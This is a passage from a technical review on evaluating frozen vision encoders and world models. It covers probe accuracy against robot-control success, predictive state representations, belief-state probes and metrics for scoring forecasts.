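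The average of the patch vectors is often enough to recognise a mug, but it can lose the mug's location because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. If each vector described only what its patch contains, moving the mug from the left of the picture to the right would rearrange the vectors and leave their average unchanged. Real patch vectors also carry some information about their own position, which may be why the robots still succeeded occasionally.

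Linear probes can recover positions from LeWM's single vector, but LeWM learned by predicting how scenes change under actions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 had no such training. How relevant a probe's accuracy is to control depends on whether the probe reads the same vector that the policy or planner will use.

### Better vision, worse control

DINOv2 and DINOv3 both come in small, base and large versions, so they can be compared at the same size. DINOv3 scores 1.65 to 6.37 mIoU points higher than DINOv2 on ADE20k and 1.9 to 2.9 points higher on NAVI, a benchmark for finding the same point on an object in different photographs. But robots using DINOv3 succeed less often than those using DINOv2, by 1.06 to 8.56 percentage points on RoboCasa and by 18.94 to 22.33 on RoboTwin.

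DINOv2 cuts images into slightly smaller patches than DINOv3, so the policy receives 256 vectors per view from DINOv2 and 196 from DINOv3. Liang and colleagues tested whether this explains the gap by enlarging DINOv3's input to produce 400 vectors. DINOv3's success on RoboTwin rose by 4.17 points but was still 14.78 points below DINOv2's.

The encoders ranked in the same order on a physical two-armed robot. Over three tasks with 100 trials each, success averaged 49.67% with DINOv2, 41.00% with DINOv3 and 17.00% with CLIP. The gap between the two DINO encoders is about twice its standard error, but DINOv2 also led in both simulations and on each of the three tasks.

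DINOv3 does much better when it is fine-tuned, so an encoder's rank for control depends on whether the user intends to freeze it. When Liang and colleagues trained the encoders together with the policy, DINOv3's success on RoboTwin rose from 30.44% to 48.61%, close to DINOv2's 51.61%. On RoboCasa, with a separate policy for each task, DINOv3 overtook DINOv2 by 41.94% to 39.72%. DINOv3 evidently encodes most of what the tasks require, or can learn it quickly, but its frozen features don't provide it in a form that this policy can use.

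### When two benchmarks disagree

The rankings of the 20 encoders on RoboCasa and RoboTwin correlate at only ρ = 0.43. DepthVLM comes first on RoboTwin and sixteenth on RoboCasa. The suites differ in robots, cameras, tasks and training data, so it is impossible to say which difference matters most. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer. Taking features from the sixteenth layer of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, instead of the last layer, raised success by 10.66 points on RoboCasa and lowered it by 0.72 points on RoboTwin.

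Any score that gives each encoder one fixed number has to contend with this disagreement. Suppose the score has a rank correlation of a with success on one suite and b with success on the other, and the two suites correlate at r. The three numbers must satisfy

a² + b² + r² − 2abr ≤ 1

The two suites' encoder rankings correlate at r = 0.43, so a score that matched one ranking perfectly would correlate at only 0.43 with the other. No fixed score can match both, but the best even compromise would correlate at about 0.85 with each. The ImageNet probe falls far below that, so the disagreement between the suites explains only a small part of its failure.

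### Reading out the commanded motion

Liang and colleagues also looked for a cheap measurement that does predict success. Their most successful one, an inverse-dynamics readout, receives the patch vectors of two frames 16 steps apart and predicts the motion that the robot was commanded to make between them. The exact target is

aₜ₊₁₅ − sₜ

where sₜ is the robot's joint configuration in the first frame and aₜ₊₁₅ is the configuration it was told to reach by the end. A second probe decodes sₜ itself, and a third finds the position of the task's object. All three are small transformers, so they are nonlinear probes. The table shows how their errors correlate with success across the encoders that are purely visual, which excludes the three vision-language models. Low error should go with high success, so a strongly negative number is good.

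| Probe error | RoboCasa, one policy per task | RoboCasa, shared policy | RoboTwin, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded motion, two frames | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.75 |
| Commanded motion, one frame | −0.42 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| Robot's joint configuration | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.62 |
| Object position (four tasks) | not measured | not measured | −0.54 |

Of these figures, only the −0.75 on RoboTwin remains significant after correcting for the number of measurements tested. Its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.40, and the figure stays between −0.88 and −0.70 when any one family of encoders is removed.

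The second row makes it doubtful that a good encoder for robots is one that captures motion. A probe that sees a single frame can't observe the motion, yet its errors predict success about as well, and slightly better on RoboCasa. The target includes the robot's starting configuration, which is visible in one image, and encoders with low error on the motion also tend to have low error on the configuration (ρ of about 0.8 on both suites). Much of the readout's predictive power may therefore come from how clearly the encoder represents the robot's body.

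The readout is also unreliable for choosing an encoder, which is the use people would most want it for. Suppose a laboratory can train policies for only five of the 20 encoders and picks the five with the lowest readout error. On RoboTwin, the best of these five reaches 53.22%, close to the overall best of 53.67% and above the 50.52% expected from five random picks. On RoboCasa with a shared policy, the best of the five reaches 31.22%, slightly below the 32.17% expected from random picks. With one policy per task, the shortlist does clearly worse than random picks, at 32.61% against 36.32%. Even on RoboTwin, a shortlist of three does worse than three random picks.

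The readout error also does not predict how changing an encoder affects success. The giant version of DINOv2 has a lower readout error than the base version but also a lower success rate. Among five encoders that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on RoboTwin, the readout error before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with success afterwards (−0.10). Fine-tuning lowered the readout error and improved the policy for all five encoders, even though it made object positions harder to decode from four of them.

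On RoboCasa, the best predictor of success was the share of the feature map's variation that is spatially smooth, meaning that it changes slowly from patch to patch. Measuring this share requires no labels. Its correlation with success was 0.74 with separate policies and 0.68 with a shared one. On RoboTwin, the correlation was 0.34, which was not statistically significant.

### Decoding the simulator's state

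The main evidence that a linear probe can predict control performance comes from *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026). They trained a linear probe to predict the full state of the simulated world instead of a category. This state consists of each object's position, orientation, size and material, along with the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the pose of its gripper.

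To predict an object's state, they average the encoder's features inside a box around the object and apply a linear map. For the scene-wide quantities, they average over the whole image and apply another. The accuracies for different quantities have different units, so they rescale each one across the encoders under comparison:

score for one quantity = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r is the encoder's result on that quantity, and r_min and r_max are the worst and best results of any encoder. The final score is the mean over all quantities. If three encoders have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for position, they receive 1, 0.875 and 0 on that quantity. These scores are relative, so adding one very bad encoder to the comparison pushes all the others closer together.

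Dong and colleagues applied this to nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, and R3M, trained on videos of people handling objects. They then trained a policy on each frozen encoder, using 50 demonstrations per task, and ran it 100 times on every task. The tasks came from the simulators MetaWorld, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv, the last of which imitates two real robot set-ups. The table gives Pearson's r between each score and the success rate.

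| Simulator | State | ImageNet | Segmentation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld (50 tasks) | 0.69 | 0.59 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot (6 tasks) | 0.87 | −0.66 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm (4 tasks) | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.48 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

State decoding had the highest correlation with control performance in every row. The correlation for ImageNet accuracy averaged almost zero but varied widely between rows. In MetaWorld, whose pictures look like simple cartoons, it was nearly as high as the correlation for state decoding. On the simulated Google robot, better classifiers tended to be worse encoders for control. A researcher who tested only one of these simulators could therefore have concluded that better classifiers make better encoders for control, or that they make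 worse ones.

With nine encoders, r must exceed about 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and two of the four state correlations are only just above that. In RoboCasa, the differences between encoders come almost entirely from sixteen of the 24 tasks, because no encoder succeeded more than 8% of the time on the eight pick-and-place tasks.

The pattern held under several variations. Replacing the policy with a simpler network made little difference. On navigation tasks in RoboCasa, the correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.44 for segmentation. For one small encoder on MetaWorld, fitting and scoring the linear maps took about 4 minutes, while training and testing a policy took about 30 hours.

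Dong and colleagues reproduced two of the WidowX tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes, on a real arm with five of the encoders. Real success rates had a correlation of about 0.71 with state scores from the simulator. This result is encouraging but weak, because with five encoders even a correlation of 0.85 could easily be luck.

Dong and colleagues went beyond correlation by fine-tuning five encoders on MetaWorld, first with the policy's loss alone and then with an added loss for predicting the state. With the added loss, success rose for all five, by between 2.8 percentage points for DINOv2 and 7.2 for MoCo v3. Teaching an encoder to represent the state therefore seems to make it more useful for control, as one would expect if the correlation reflected a real dependence.

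### What the state probe receives for free

The state probe has two advantages that a robot lacks. The simulator provides exact labels for every quantity, including ones that are hard to measure in a laboratory. It also provides a box around each object, which Dong and colleagues obtain from the simulator's outline of the object. The linear map doesn't receive the box's coordinates, so it still has to read the object's position from the features, but it never has to find the object or tell it apart from its neighbours. The policy has to do both without boxes, so the probe's score could be too high for an encoder that makes objects hard to find.

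Both advantages can be reduced. For the real arm, Dong and colleagues also computed scores from states estimated with a 3D object detector and the robot's own sensors. The correlation with real success fell from 0.71 to 0.53, which was still higher than the 0.35 correlation for a trained policy's action-prediction error.

Weighting all quantities equally also causes trouble. On the WidowX tasks, the encoder MAE has a high state score but a mediocre success rate. It is the best of the nine at predicting object positions and shapes, which matter little for success there, and poor at most of the quantities that matter more. When Dong and colleagues searched for the best subset of quantities, they found orientation and joint angles for MetaWorld (r = 0.87) and position and shape for RoboCasa (r = 0.85). They chose these subsets after seeing the success rates, so the correlations are too optimistic.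 Still, the two subsets don't overlap, which indicates that the quantities an encoder should represent depend on the task.

Liang and colleagues' own state probe gave weaker results, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.62 once the sign is reversed so that higher is better. Their probe is very different from the other one, decoding only the robot's joint configuration and not the objects the robot has to handle. It is also nonlinear, so it should have had the advantage if linearity were the main weakness of probes. Liang and colleagues also compared 14 to 17 visual encoders instead of nine, and used a humanoid with dexterous hands instead of a single arm with a gripper, even in the tests that both studies call RoboCasa.

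The closest equivalent to Dong and colleagues' object-level probe is the object-position readout on RoboTwin. Its correlation was 0.54, again with the sign reversed, but fell to 0.05 when Liang and colleagues added the three vision-language models, which had the highest success rates on RoboTwin. Dong and colleagues didn't test any models of this type, so it is unknown whether their score would rank such models correctly.

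### Earlier alternatives to ImageNet accuracy

Doubts about ImageNet accuracy as a guide for robotics are older than these two studies. *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on 15 frozen encoders, then tested the policies with lighting, textures and distracting objects that were absent from the demonstrations. Among vision transformers, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of success under these changes.

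How closely an encoder's attention maps match the outlines of objects predicted success much better than classification accuracy did. In a vision transformer, these maps show how strongly each patch of the image influences the encoder's summary of it, and in some encoders they trace objects without being trained to. Burns and colleagues measured how well the maps in the last layer overlapped with the true outlines, which requires no training, and found a strong correlation with success. In a small test on a real robot, the robot picked up a screwdriver in 4 of 10 attempts when using an encoder with good outlines, but never did with one designed for robotics that had poorer outlines.

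The newer results limit how far this finding extends. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, segmentation accuracy correlated moderately with success on RoboCasa and weakly or negatively elsewhere. In HIVE-Bench, there was practically no correlation. But both studies scored a segmentation model trained on top of the encoder, not the raw attention maps. Burns and colleagues also asked only which policies still work after a change in appearance. RoboTwin does vary lighting, textures and clutter, and segmentation accuracy didn't help predict success there either, so the finding seems unlikely to hold generally.

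In *Light-weight Probing of Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the probe linear but changed the label, as Dong and colleagues later did. They trained linear probes on Atari video games to predict the reward in a given state and the action an expert player would choose there. Both probes' scores correlated strongly with how well agents learned to play from the same features, and probing took up to 600 times less computation than training the agents.

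Action labels have had mixed success since then. Liang and colleagues' readout of the commanded motion also predicts an action, but it uses the frames before and after the action, so it tests whether the features reveal what the robot did instead of what it should do next. Dong and colleagues tried something closer to the expert-action probe, training a policy on five demonstrations per task and scoring it by its error in predicting the demonstrator's actions. The average correlation with success was −0.29, compared with 0.75 for state decoding. Five demonstrations may be too few to train a policy well, so this is a harsh test, but it shows that a label taken directly from the task can fail as a predictor.

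### Linearity or the label?

Liang and colleagues tested two classifiers on the same ImageNet categories, which helps separate the two explanations. Besides the linear probe, they used a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which finds the training images with the most similar latents and adopts their most common label, so it isn't limited to linear boundaries. The correlation between its accuracy and success was 0.02 on RoboCasa and 0.35 on RoboTwin, almost the same as the linear probe's 0.07 and 0.38. Using a nonlinear classifier therefore didn't make ImageNet accuracy a better predictor of success. The ImageNet scores in Dong and colleagues' table also come from a nearest-neighbours classifier, and their correlations average −0.02.

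Changing the label has a much larger effect. Dong and colleagues' linear maps reach an average of 0.75 with the same encoders, policies and tasks. Dai and colleagues' results also suggest that the label matters, because classification and segmentation performance can move in opposite directions during a single training run, even though a linear probe can measure both.

So the error comes mainly from the choice of label. Linearity may account for some of the rest, because neither 2026 study fitted both linear and nonlinear probes to the same physical quantities and compared how well each predicts robot success. That experiment would take little extra work, because a policy has already been trained and tested for every encoder. It would not test forecasting, because all of these robot policies react to what the cameras show and never have to predict the next frame.

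## What must a representation retain to predict the future?

A world model, unlike a reactive policy, has to forecast. If its latents omit information about future motion, that information stays missing for the rest of the rollout.

A single photograph of a pendulum shows its angle exactly, so a linear probe for the angle's sine and cosine can reach an R² of 1. The photograph doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging. A one-metre pendulum that is 10° to the right of its lowest point and moving at 50° per second will be at about 14.5° a tenth of a second later if it is swinging to the right, and at about 4.5° if it is swinging to the left. When the two directions are equally common, the forecast from the photograph with the lowest average squared error is halfway between the two positions, at about 9.5°, and it is wrong by about 5° every time.

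Comparing two photographs taken a moment apart reveals an object's velocity. LeWM's predictor can likewise compare recent latents, so a fair test of what the model retains about motion should probe those latents together. In practice, velocity seems harder to recover than position. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* decoded it less accurately from trained models.

### State as a list of predictions

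Call everything an agent has done and observed so far its history, h. A summary φ(h) is sufficient for prediction if, for any sequence of future actions,

P(future observations | h, actions) = P(future observations | φ(h), actions)

If a summary of the history is enough to predict the future, two histories with the same summary must have the same future. The full history is always enough, but it grows without limit, so the aim is to find a shorter summary.

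*Predictive Representations of State*, by Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), builds the summary from predictions. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "push left, see a light, push right, see nothing". Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation (PSR) if their predictions determine the prediction of every other test.

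The example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the agent one step left or right with equal probability, and a step past either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" sends the agent to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. If the agent starts at the right-hand end, the probabilities of two tests change as follows.

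| Floats since the last reset | Reset now and see 1 | Float once, then reset and see 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

Like the photograph of the pendulum, the first test alone can be the same for situations with different futures. It gives 0.5 after both one float and two. The two tests together are enough, because every row has a different pair of numbers, so the pair determines the rest of the sequence. A record of the last ten actions would not be enough, because it would be the same after eleven floats as after thirteen, while the probability of seeing 1 is slightly lower after thirteen.

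With only two tests, the agent can't update its predictions by taking weighted sums. With five tests it can. If pₖ is the probability of seeing 1 on a reset after k more floats, then

p₄ = 0.0625 + 0.75 p₂ − 0.0625 p₀

In the first row of the table, this gives 0.0625 + 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.375, which is correct. Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR never needs more tests than there are hidden states in the smallest partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for the same system. A POMDP, the conventional model, tracks the probability of being in each hidden state.

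*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) derives the same idea from an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test and the probability P(test | history) in each cell. Two histories are in the same state for prediction if their rows are identical. A linear PSR needs as many tests as the table's rank, which is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A PSR can represent a system of rank 3 that no POMDP with a finite number of states can reproduce, because a PSR's weights may be negative, like the −0.0625 above, whereas a POMDP's weights are probabilities.

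In a system of finite rank, the probability of every test is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a few core tests. If linear probes recover those core probabilities from a latent without error, some linear probe can recover the probability of any future event from the same latent. So linear probes can measure predictive state, as long as their targets are future observations under specified actions.

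### What a task allows a model to discard

A predictive state covers everything the agent might observe, including things irrelevant to its task. Suppose a lamp behind the pendulum switches on or off at random every few seconds, and the agent only has to keep the pendulum upright. The lamp's current state helps predict the next image, so a predictive state must include it, even though the agent doesn't need it to balance the pendulum.

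Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define a summary that can leave the lamp out. A summary z of the history is an information state if it meets two conditions for every action a:

E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a]

P(next z | h, a) = P(next z | z, a)

The summary has to predict the reward and its own next value, but not the next observation. The pendulum's angle and velocity meet both conditions, so the summary can omit the lamp. Subramanian and colleagues prove that an agent can compute an optimal policy from any information state. They also bound the reward lost when a summary meets the conditions only approximately. The second result matters more in practice because a trained encoder will rarely meet the conditions exactly.

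Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) show in *Bridging State and History Representations* that many methods for training agents aim to meet these same two conditions, and they call a representation that meets both self-predictive. The second condition is not enough on its own, because a collapsed encoder also meets it.

An agent can also satisfy the reward condition without learning to predict rewards. Let Q(z, a) be the largest total future reward it can expect after taking action a, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If the latent predicts itself and gives the correct Q, the reward follows by subtraction:

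E[reward | z, a] = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

where z′ is the next latent and a′ the next action. Ni and colleagues used this result to train agents with a single additional loss for predicting the next latent. They then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. Agents trained to predict the whole next observation got worse much faster as the noise increased than agents trained to predict the next latent. But on 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, predicting observations worked better. Discarding detail seems to help when much of it is irrelevant, and to hurt when rewards are too rare to show what is relevant.

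Bisimulation, an older way to decide what a model can discard, merges states into groups. Two states belong in the same group if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Bisimulation merges two pendulum states that differ only in the lamp. It separates the left-swinging and right-swinging pendulums at 10°, even if their rewards are equal at that moment, because they soon reach angles with different rewards. In fully observed systems, a self-predictive encoder produces this kind of grouping.

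Value equivalence allows a model to discard even more, including correct predictions of what happens next. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they give the same Bellman updates. For a value function v, the update is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

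E[reward + γ v(next state)]

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the update is 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. A model that wrongly predicts the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, gives the same update. If a second value function makes the third state worth 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the model's update falls to 2.8, while the true one is still 5.5. The more policies and value functions a model must give correct updates for, the fewer errors it can make. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle explains part of the success of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model.

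A representation that is sufficient for one task may fail a probe for the full state because it drops information the task doesn't need. Suppose an evaluation averages the R² for the pendulum's angle, its velocity and the lamp. An encoder that retains the angle and velocity but drops the lamp scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, and retains what balancing requires. Another that retains the angle and the lamp but drops the velocity also scores 0.67, but a controller using it will balance the pendulum poorly. The average can't distinguish the two encoders, so researchers should report the R² for each quantity separately and specify which quantities the task needs.

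Discarding information is harder to justify in LeWM, because its goal images may show anything a camera can see. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* therefore calls a model faithful only if different states of the environment always have different latents. This requirement is meant to let the same model be used for many tasks.

### Two routes to the same corner

In a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, researchers can test for predictive state directly. A model should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. If the histories lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned both requirements into scores for models that generate sequences in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

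"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" explains why checking only the next step is too easy a test. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full. Most pairs of boards can be told apart only by long sequences of moves.

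The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Transformers learned to continue a list of directions such as "north, east", given a starting point and a destination. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The first found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections. A linear probe on the last layer also recovered the current intersection with high accuracy.

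The compression score tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The distinction scores use routes that lead to different states. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that truly distinguish the states, and recall is the share of the true ones that the model finds. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each turn in it a probability above 1%. A separate test sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. All figures in the table are percentages.

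| Training routes | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction precision / recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detour on 1% of turns | Detour on 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91 | 10 | 35 / 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Altered shortest paths | 92 | 5 | 37 / 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 / 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The probe ranks the random-walk model first, but its scores understate how much the models differ. Between the first and last rows, the probe's accuracy differs by 8 points, while the share of valid routes with 10% detours differs by 92. The shortest-path training routes average about 41 tokens, so with detours on 1% of turns, only about a third of routes should contain a detour, and success falls by 30 points. A single detour therefore seems to have ruined almost every route in which it occurred.

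Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so scattered mistakes don't explain the result. Yet the model handled detours well despite its compression score of 50%, producing 97% valid routes even when half of the turns were detours. In this experiment, the distinction scores matched robustness to detours better than the compression score did.

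The distinction scores may be somewhat unfair to the shortest-path models. Their training data contain no needlessly long routes, so they learn to give legal but pointless turns a very low probability, and those turns count as forbidden under the 1% threshold. The detour results don't depend on this threshold, but they don't show where the failure arises. After a detour, the latent may no longer encode the intersection, or it may still encode it while the output layers fail to use it. Running the intersection probe after each detour would help distinguish these explanations.

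Evidence from another kind of planner suggests that the second explanation is possible. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to write plans for problems such as stacking blocks. Some versions were poor at giving valid actions a higher probability than invalid ones, yet linear probes on their internal features could separate the two. So a poor score on a test of outputs doesn't prove that the representation lacks the state. This matters for world models because a separate planner may be able to use information that the model's own outputs don't reflect. Emami and colleagues also found, as in the taxi experiment, that training on random walks generally produced better world models than training on optimal plans.

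### What a model extrapolates from

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test which quantities guide a model on a new task by fine-tuning it on many small artificial datasets. Each dataset's labels depend only on the true state. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the model's predictions on new inputs show which kind of rule it tends to learn. If its earlier training has organised it around the state, it should make the same prediction for inputs in the same state.

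A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. But when it was fine-tuned separately on 100 datasets whose labels were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, the resulting models often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

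They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a model the true state instead, the same search recovered the correct law.

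Part of this failure may come from choosing force as the target. A light planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, so a summary that predicts every future position can omit the mass, even though the force depends on it. But that wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas also omit the distance, which is plainly visible in the data.

Vafa and colleagues' experiments on the board game Othello suggest what the models learn instead. They fine-tuned models to predict random labels assigned to boards, so two sequences of moves leading to the same board had the same label. A transformer trained on millions of games gave matching predictions for such sequences 70% of the time, about the same as an untrained one (71%). It was worse at giving different boards different predictions (62% compared with 84%). The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same legal next moves.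 When they predicted a board incorrectly, the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the right one. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict the next legal move, but it loses differences that matter later, as the first column of the float-and-reset table does.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model's design caused much of its failure. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated when training began. After training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may miss a nonlinear encoding, and the model's accurate forecasts suggest that it kept more precise information about position in some form.

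They trained new transformers on a simpler set of orbits, using continuous coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to continue from imperfect inputs. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. They call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian, after Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses.

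Both networks can retain enough information to predict the orbit. The strength of the sun's pull is the same in all of these simulations, so two successive positions are enough to determine the whole future orbit, as are the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel. The force depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive. The lower force score of the network given 100 positions therefore doesn't mean that it lacks information it needs for forecasting. Longer contexts gave more accurate forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. An experimenter who used the force probe to choose a forecaster would have picked the less accurate one.

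The reply also leaves the original question partly open. It relies on linear probes, so it doesn't establish that the two-position network would learn the right force law from a small dataset. Liu and colleagues speculate that such a network should generalise better to unfamiliar orbits.

### A probe for beliefs

An experimenter who knows the process that generates the data can give a linear probe a better target than force or position, namely the belief of an ideal observer. This observer assigns a probability to each hidden state of the process and updates these probabilities after each observation. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out which of the three comes next.

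| Bits seen so far | Belief that the next bit is (the fixed 0, the fixed 1, random) | Probability that the next bit is 0 | Probability that the bit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for the bit after it. A network could therefore predict the next bit just as well without distinguishing them. The last column is a weighted sum of the belief's entries, with weights 0, ½ and 1, and the probability of any longer sequence is also a weighted sum of those entries. If a linear probe recovers the belief from a latent, every future probability is therefore a linear function of that latent, as in a linear PSR.

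Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of processes like this one. The first process has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about them form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the network's 64 internal features reproduced the fractal, even on held-out data when fitted on only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle, so the regression did not produce the fractal on its own. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

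The second process generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. So the network retained distinctions that its next prediction didn't need. The last layer alone did not contain all of these distinctions, and the regression succeeded only when it used every layer together. An experimenter who probed just the last layer would have concluded that the network had not learned the beliefs.

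These processes have a handful of hidden states that the experimenters chose. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind the video from a robot's camera, but a recording shows what happened next, and a probe can be trained to predict that. For the pendulum, a probe trained to predict the angle a tenth of a second later would reveal the 5° error that a probe for the present angle cannot detect.

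## Do features that describe the present well also forecast well?

The probe for the pendulum's future angle tests one quantity in one encoder. Finding out whether encoders that describe the present well also support good forecasts requires measuring both abilities in many encoders. The broadest comparison so far found that encoders better at one were usually better at the other. This relationship was weak for point tracking, though, and less consistent among the strongest encoders.

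### One forecaster for nine encoders

Walker, Vélez and colleagues (2025) compared nine frozen vision models in *Frozen Forecasting*, a study mostly from Google DeepMind. Seven of the models were trained on video and two, DINOv2 and SigLIP, on still images. For each model, they trained readouts, small attention networks that turn its latents into one of four descriptions of a scene: its pixels, the distance of each surface from the camera, the tracks of individual points, or boxes around moving objects. They trained the readouts only on real frames, then froze them.

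They also trained a forecaster for each encoder, using the same five-layer transformer design. It takes the latents of 4 frames and generates latents for the next 12. The fixed readouts then decode these forecasts.

Measuring the distance between forecast and real latents is simpler than using readouts but can mislead, because an encoder whose latents hardly change is easy to forecast and may still be useless. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) blanked out random blocks of video and compared the resulting latents with the originals. VideoPrism's latents kept a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, yet a probe's accuracy at recognising the action fell to 2.7%. The latents of V-JEPA 2.1, a video model from the same family as LeWM, changed more, but the probe still scored 46.1%.

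### Scoring an uncertain future

Walker and colleagues' forecaster is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so each new draw of noise gives a different future. They drew ten futures per clip. In the pendulum example, a forecaster that always predicts 9.5°, halfway between the two possible outcomes, has a squared error of 25. One that picks 4.5° or 14.5° at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, or 50 on average. With one draw, the first forecaster therefore scores better on average, even though 9.5° never occurs. With ten draws, at least one of the second forecaster's picks is exactly right in all but about one case in a thousand.

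Picking the best of ten has a weakness too, because it rewards scattered guesses. With one encoder, the best depth error fell from 0.119 to 0.087 as the number of samples rose from 5 to 15, while the average error stayed at about 0.19. Walker and colleagues therefore added the Fréchet distance, which compares all the forecasts with all the real outcomes. They turn each trajectory into a vector, fit a multidimensional bell curve to each of the two sets, and compute

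FD² = ‖μ_g − μ_p‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_p − 2(Σ_g Σ_p)^½)

where μ_g and Σ_g are the mean and covariance of the real trajectories, μ_p and Σ_p are those of the forecasts, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. A point's track over 12 frames has 24 coordinates. For a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The real pendulum angles have a mean of 9.5° and a standard deviation of 5°, so the random picker gets 0 and the forecaster that always says 9.5° gets 25.

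Shuffling the forecasts among the clips wouldn't change the distance, so a low distance doesn't mean that each forecast suits its own clip. The distance also depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets, so a bell curve centred on 9.5° would score as well as the random picker.

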